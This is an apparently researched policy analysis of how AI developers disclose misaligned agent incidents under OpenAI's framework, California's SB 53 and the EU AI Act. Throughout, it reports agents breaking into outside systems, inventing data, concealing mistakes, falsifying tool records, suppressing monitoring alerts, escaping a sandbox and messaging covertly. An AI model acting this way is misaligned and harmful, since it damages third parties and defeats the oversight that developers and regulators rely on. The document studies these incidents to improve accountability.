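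### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI announced that it would report misaligned behavior regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it could collect several cases in one report. It published six cases with the announcement. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

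- An unreleased model from the Astra family added instructions to its own work summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model that couldn't find some earnings figures searched GitHub for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made the figures up.
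- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services, in October 2025 and January 2026, so that they could cite the data or search for the image.
- Agents in separate training runs used Artifactory as a message board, a practice that OpenAI had already described in August.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although their instructions allowed only local files.

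Most of these cases reportedly occurred during training or testing, and none clearly occurred during use by a customer. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior "observed in the last six months", but the earliest happened in October, eleven months before publication. These can both be true if OpenAI's staff first noticed the October case in the spring or later, which would mean discovery alone took about five months or more.

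According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the six incidents it disclosed were not a complete list and did not represent the full range of severity. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* cites a Reuters source who said the company had identified roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI disclosed about a quarter of the incidents it had identified.

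Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the same numbers but calls them aims, and adds that complex investigations have no fixed timetable. Neither account specifies when these periods begin. Publishing within six days of discovering an incident would be quick, but if the period begins only when somebody declares a case ready, publication could come long after the discovery.

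Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for large investigations. OpenAI's fixed time targets therefore apply mainly to cases that affect nobody outside the company, while a break-in to another company's servers has no deadline. Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because disclosing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it invites further attacks, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. A separate, much shorter target for private notice would let OpenAI warn the owner quickly without publishing the flaw too early, but neither account mentions one.

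### How long disclosure took

The table gives dates for four cases or groups of cases from 2026. All the agents were working for their developers, in research, evaluation or internal use, though the leaked images came from ChatGPT users.

| Case | Event | Developer aware | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 |
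| OpenAI: 53 user images | Unknown | Unknown | Not individually | September 25 |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | Unknown | October 9 |
| OpenAI: other cases behind its notices to dozens of third parties | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | September 25, in summary |

The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from these messages. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal evaluation when it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the responsible agency,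 Services Australia, on September 10.

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 83 days after the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day more because it uses the US date of the break-in, June 18, and the Australian date of the email, September 10. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but the email was about a vulnerability that other people could have been exploiting in the meantime.

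OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. They took until September 15 to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office learned of it on September 19, so the government caused part of the delay. The September 16 framework would not have helped much, because it puts cases involving a third party on the slow track. If OpenAI had applied its twelve-day target from August 12, it would have published by August 28, almost two weeks before it told the agency.

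PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted users' images, which the company had stored in anonymized form for training, to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. OpenAI says that its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from matching the images to the users again. These privacy protections therefore also prevent OpenAI from warning the users, who may never learn of the leak. OpenAI has had most of the images removed, but it has not disclosed when the agents posted them.

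The last row covers the most cases but is mostly blank. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents used publicly available keys to read US Census data and reposted data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI expects its review to take months. A summary like this adds to the count of known incidents, but readers can't use it to check how quickly OpenAI told each organisation.

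Any average of these disclosure lags will also be too short, because it leaves out the incidents that are still secret. Suppose half of all incidents become public after three months and half after a year. Someone who checks four months after a group of incidents will see only the quick half and conclude that disclosure takes three months.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

A developer that reports a break-in may be giving evidence to the police. Australia's deputy prime minister said that the Medicare case raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed an offense. Lawyers will advise caution, and a company that is still investigating can always delay publication to check another fact. Publication also takes staff time, and competitors can quote what is published.

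Affected organisations may also prefer silence. On September 18, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". This was understandable, since the agency was still repairing the portal and had rated the incident as low in impact. But a public body with a vulnerable website wants to avoid bad publicity, as the developer does, and if both must agree, either can delay publication.

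Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish have few options inside the company. Fried and Sabin report that employees can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, and most companies have a similar rule. The law may protect some disclosures, but the rule still makes it risky for employees to go outside the company when senior leaders want to wait.

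Waiting to disclose is also risky if someone else may publish first. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It said it had not disclosed the German wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That explanation was less convincing after Reuters published the story than it would have been before.

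Disclosure can also help a company influence the rules it will have to follow. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the reports would inform shared standards and regulations. An incident report can also advertise the model, since one that escapes a sandbox in an hour is evidently capable. Without making the reports less accurate, these motives give companies more reason to disclose interesting cases they have already fixed than embarrassing ones they haven't.

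The incentives also change when competitors disclose. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months late. A company that admits to a break-in looks less reckless if three others already have. This may partly explain why so many disclosures came within a few months of each other, and it suggests that they could become rare again if one large developer stopped making them.

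### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. After METR's two pilots, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement.

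The proposal would remove several weaknesses of METR's spring assessment. Terms agreed in advance would govern what evaluators can see, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the system matures, to a government.

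Embedded evaluators could improve the later steps between an agent's misaligned act and its public disclosure. While the agents were still running, evaluators could ask why staff had dismissed an alert, instead of reconstructing the decision months later. They might also make it harder to keep a case in "investigation" indefinitely, because somebody outside the chain of command would know it existed.

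Developers worry that evaluators will see trade secrets or uncover improprieties that create legal and reputational risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervision and clear rules on what evaluators may take off site. These measures would probably protect trade secrets. The legal risk is harder to remove, because a company that expects a finding to appear in court will want lawyers involved before anyone writes it down.

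Evaluators also can't read more than a tiny fraction of the transcripts. METR's pilots involved one person for three weeks and three people for six days, while Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts. Evaluators would therefore mostly be checking whether the developer's own monitoring works. They would also depend on the developer's willingness to keep hosting them, unless a contract or law protected their access. And because the proposal focuses on internal use, evaluators would learn little about customers' agents.

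### Regular reports on internal use

An easier remedy is for developers to publish regular reports about the agents they use themselves. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a developer should write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain why that use is safe. They point out that companies usually use their most capable models internally before the public hears of them. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Internal models may also have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code.

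Developers would report under the same three headings as METR's assessment: means, motive and opportunity. Means would cover how capable the model is, including whether it can reason covertly. Motive would cover observed misbehavior, cheating in training and "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Opportunity would cover the model's permissions, the monitoring of its work and tests of the safeguards. Information about the risk from employees would go mainly to regulators in confidence, because it could help a dishonest insider.

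A developer has to publish a regular report even when it has found nothing, which is an advantage over OpenAI's incident framework. Readers could then distinguish a company that searched and found no misbehavior from one that never looked. But the developer is arguing for the safety of its own model and has considerable discretion over what to include. Embedded evaluators could check the report's numbers, so the two proposals work better together.

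The most useful number would be the share of internal agent activity that a monitor reads. Neither METR's summaries, which describe monitoring of variable quality, nor OpenAI's July account gives this figure. Without it, even an honestly reported incident count is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer reports 12 confirmed incidents in a year and its monitors recognize 80 percent of the misbehavior they read. The true total is probably about 17 if they read 90 percent of all activity and about 150 if they read 10 percent, assuming agents behave the same way in unmonitored runs.

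Publishing the share as a single percentage for the whole company would reveal very little to an attacker, or a future model, looking for unmonitored systems. Details of which systems lack monitoring could help them, so developers have a fair reason to keep those details confidential.

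## California's SB 53

When disclosure is voluntary, a developer can decide that a case isn't ready, or isn't serious enough, to publish. California's SB 53 slightly limits that discretion for developers of the most powerful models. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of that term, and the state office that receives the reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

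### Who must report, and what

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

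SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

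| Critical safety incident | Further conditions | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorization | Death or bodily injury results | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Far too little damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | No injury |
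| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send later findings but doesn't have to.

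Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that informing the state does not mean informing the public. Each year from January 1, 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

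The Office does not appear to have published any figures yet. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of such summaries, shows that the first is due on January 1, 2027, and that none has been filed. A first total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incident occurred, that developers discovered none, or that they decided none of their cases qualified.

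### Applying the definition to the break-in

The break-in was clearly not one of the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. It does match two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control. It falls outside the definition only because its scale was too small.

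The injury requirement was apparently a late change. An explainer on the bill, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, attributes it to amendments. The law's whistleblower section still has a broader definition, which also covers the theft of a model's weights if it causes property damage.

The remaining possibility is deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, examines each of the conditions and concludes that whether they are met is "far from clear".

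They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but they were writing in July, when nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's findings a month later strengthen the case, because dozens of agents had worked on falsifying their own tool records. However, the falsifications METR noticed were only small tests, and the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that didn't exist. But the scorer they imagined was OpenAI's, and the law covers deception used "to subvert" a developer's monitoring. That wording doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed.

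The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. It belongs only to the provision on deception, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena say the test arguably falls outside the exception. KQED overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

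The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that this incident was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. The case for increased risk is that hundreds of agents broke into a company's production systems while no monitor at their developer flagged them, and the same skills could do far more harm at a hospital or a power company. The law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. The break-in certainly demonstrated more risk than most officials would have assumed in June, but it's less clear that it demonstrated more than OpenAI's earlier tests of the models had.

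A developer has most of the evidence on all of these points and is the first to decide whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require anyone to have this information before filing, because reports are supposed to produce it.

### The Office's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither was reported as saying which condition the attack failed to meet.

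Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He may have had confidential information, but there was no public evidence yet about falsified tool records. His conclusion is sound for the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, but Arnold and Llerena's uncertainty seems better founded for deception. The Office's view isn't final, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a court would have to interpret the law's wording.

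A later case may fit the deception provision better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General noted that OpenAI had reported in October that internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents actually did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report.

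The provision covers only deception of the developer. It doesn't cover an agent that lies to its user, as in many of the incidents CLTR collected from X, or one that invents identities to pressure a stranger, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Even if every developer obeyed the law, the state would hear very little about misbehavior by customers' agents unless somebody was injured.

### The clock starts at discovery

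Both deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to look for one. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. It faces a penalty if it doesn't follow the framework, but it writes the framework itself and so decides how much searching to promise.

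Suppose two developers each have ten incidents that meet the definition. One monitors its agents well and discovers and reports eight, while the other discovers and reports one. Both have obeyed the reporting rule, but the second looks much safer in the state's records. Arnold and Llerena warn of a related incentive for companies to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, when they have to report only what the assessments find and no minimum standard applies.

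The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months, and OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to record its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Even if these incidents had met the definition, the reporting period would have started only after those delays.

The law doesn't define discovery, which could matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in May, on-call staff identified it again in June, and the company connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the reporting period could start with the first sighting. If someone must first recognize the events as a critical safety incident, a company whose staff pass warnings on slowly gets more time to report than one whose staff do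 so promptly.

This problem is worst for deception, because an agent that successfully subverts its developer's monitoring also keeps the clock from starting.

The law's whistleblower protection helps a little. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for going to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. This limits how far a company can enforce a rule against telling third parties, such as OpenAI's. But the protection doesn't cover leaks to journalists, and engineers with other jobs have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't help with problems that nobody at the company has noticed.

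### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to watch for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It had fought an earlier California bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

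A duty to monitor would address the weakness in a reporting deadline that runs from discovery. OpenAI's definition, which has no injury requirement, would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the one at the Medicare portal. It would leave out the German wiki case, because the agents didn't need to bypass any security, and the July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, because it had no outside victim. The request concerned training and evaluation, so it would not cover agents working for customers.

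One objection to the change is the cost of monitoring. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, says the change would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI, though he adds that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument about small companies in 2025, when it was pushing for fewer state rules. The objection has some force, but the law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which already excludes most start-ups.

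The request seems to have come too late. The Legislature's session ended on August 31, and no amendment of this kind appears to have passed, although Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day. The AI measures described in Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) cover topics including workplace surveillance, chatbots and digital replicas of performers. Newsom did sign two bills on state oversight of independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). These bills could make it easier to require audits later, but they don't require developers to monitor their models.

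Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of some parts of the law. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", and the California Legislature gave the Office no power to change it, so widening it would require a new law.

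### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would therefore raise the same questions about deception and catastrophic risk in all three states.

The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's in other respects. How much this helps depends on the requirement. A shorter deadline speeds up reports already required under the definition but doesn't add any. An outside audit could lead to more reports, because an auditor might find an incident the developer missed or challenge a decision not to report one.

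SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have required them yearly. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right, but nobody has applied that bill's wording to a real case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

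On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco without relying on the threshold in SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. The state alleges that OpenAI violated it by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer.

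OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed or outsiders had found. These incidents occurred in tests, not customers' use, and were not necessarily all successful attacks.

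IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew about. This is a rare estimate of how often incidents pass the last of the five steps, from escalation to disclosure. It does not cover incidents that OpenAI failed to detect.

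The complaint also describes an incident on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is accurate, the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August either did not yet apply to this run or did not work.

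No court has ruled on the state's claims, and at least one detail conflicts with OpenAI's technical report. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but the technical report describes OpenAI's responders finding stolen credentials and then contacting Hugging Face. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions.

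OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged similar break-ins. That makes suing only one company look a little unfair, but the other break-ins don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. In its reply, as reported, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80.

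The state wants an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties for 80 losses of control would total $400,000. The injunction would matter far more than that sum to a company of OpenAI's size.

The suit could also lead other developers to conclude that it is safer not to keep count. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 itself, and it is now one of the most quoted facts in a case against the company. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, so that the state doesn't punish anyone for uncovering problems. But Bonta's main complaint is about inadequate safeguards and monitoring, so a developer that stopped looking for problems could give the state a stronger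 case.

### The case for a narrow threshold

Cost and the volume of reports are both reasons to keep the threshold high. Mills's sources described tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, most of them with no known harm. If developers had to report 30,000 such cases and an official spent an hour reading each one, the Office would need about 15 people working on this full-time for a year. Officials could easily overlook the few serious reports.

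Security is another concern, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired, and a state database full of such reports would attract thieves. The Legislature justified the exemption from public records partly by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The narrow wording also had a political reason. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom to write a meaningful bill "that he would sign". A broader bill might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

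These arguments are stronger against reporting everything than against lowering the threshold somewhat. Filing takes little work, because a report has four short items and the developer will usually be investigating anyway. Kimura objected to the burden of monitoring, which is much greater. If developers had to report losing control of a model even when no one was injured, OpenAI would have filed about 80 reports, judging by its own count, and the Office could easily read that many. Large developers could include totals for milder cases in the summaries of internal risk assessments that they already send the Office, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting a developer send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident, which would keep most unrepaired flaws out of the files.

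Even with a lower threshold, officials would learn much more than the public. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public when its model did the hacking. Under SB 53's current confidentiality rules, even 80 reports from OpenAI would reach the public only as part of an anonymous total in the annual summary.

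## The EU AI Act's serious-incident rules

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI did report it in the European Union. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than California's SB 53. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

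All publicly known reports to the EU concern agents in developers' own tests, so they give little guidance on how the European Commission would treat a report about a customer's agent.

### Two separate duties

The Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". One, in Article 55(1)(c), requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. This duty began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the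 market in August 2025 have a transition period.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Ordinary coding agents are not usually high-risk systems, so most of the incidents described so far could be reportable only under Article 55.

Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) predates that change and gives a start date of August 2026. The Commission took comments on the draft guidance until November 7, 2025, so the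 final text may differ. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the draft as guidance for high-risk systems, so it is useful only as an analogy for general-purpose models.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in the words quoted by DLA Piper (2025), that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* summarizes them:

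- death or serious damage to a person's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

Under SB 53, property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. The EU definition sets no monetary threshold, but what counts as "serious" is highly debatable.

### Deadlines and the reporting template

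Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Providers that haven't signed are bound only by the "without undue delay" standard. The table compares the Code's deadlines, as given by act legal, with those of Article 73, as summarized in the practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*.

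| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for widespread infringements. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the article's deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. As in California, the deadlines therefore never start for an incident that nobody notices.

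The five-day row matters most for agents, because Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches among the harms. A lawyer could read the Code as adding them to the list, or as setting a faster deadline only for breaches that cause a harm already listed. On the second reading, an agent that breaks into a server and takes nothing of value may not cause a reportable incident.

The Commission's template for general-purpose models covers much more than California's four items. In the first report, the provider gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, its own response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A fuller report adds a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the provider has noticed, such as data on near misses. The provider sends an update every four weeks and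 a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

A provider can leave gaps in the first report as long as it records what is missing. The Commission also says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Both rules make it easier to report before the provider knows exactly what its agents did.

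### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials spoke about the hacking incidents on July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI published a day after connecting its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so it must have told the Commission within about a day. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24 and published on July 30. A five-day deadline counted from July 24 would have ended on July 29, but the officials did not say which day Anthropic contacted them. They also described the contacts with both companies as bilateral, so an early briefing may not have been a formal report.

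The German wiki case is harder to judge. On September 7, three days after the independent researchers published their findings, the Commission said that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI sent the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", and that seems right. If OpenAI filed in August, the law produced a report before outsiders made the incident public, but if it filed on September 5, the researchers' findings probably prompted the report.

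Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident at all. This contradicts CNA's account and EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, which quotes Regnier confirming a report while discussing the wiki. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the incident before it became public. OpenAI probably did file a report, because the direct quotation is better evidence.

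Euractiv reported mainly on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Independent researchers said on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not sent a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

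OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, as Euractiv suggests, but its silence on RubyGems doesn't prove it. If the company is right about what its agents did, there was no listed harm to report. But whether the Commission gets a formal report depends on the company's own account of the facts, and the people who found the activity disagree with that account.

### Do the rules apply to tests?

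The Hugging Face agents were running in an evaluation, and some lawyers think this puts the break-in outside the Act. They argue that the law covers models on the market and exempts research and testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, read it the same way. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), they complained that the exemption leaves people and companies in Europe exposed to "dangerous experiments". They have a reason to describe the gap as wide, since they want it closed, but Benifei should know what the legislators meant.

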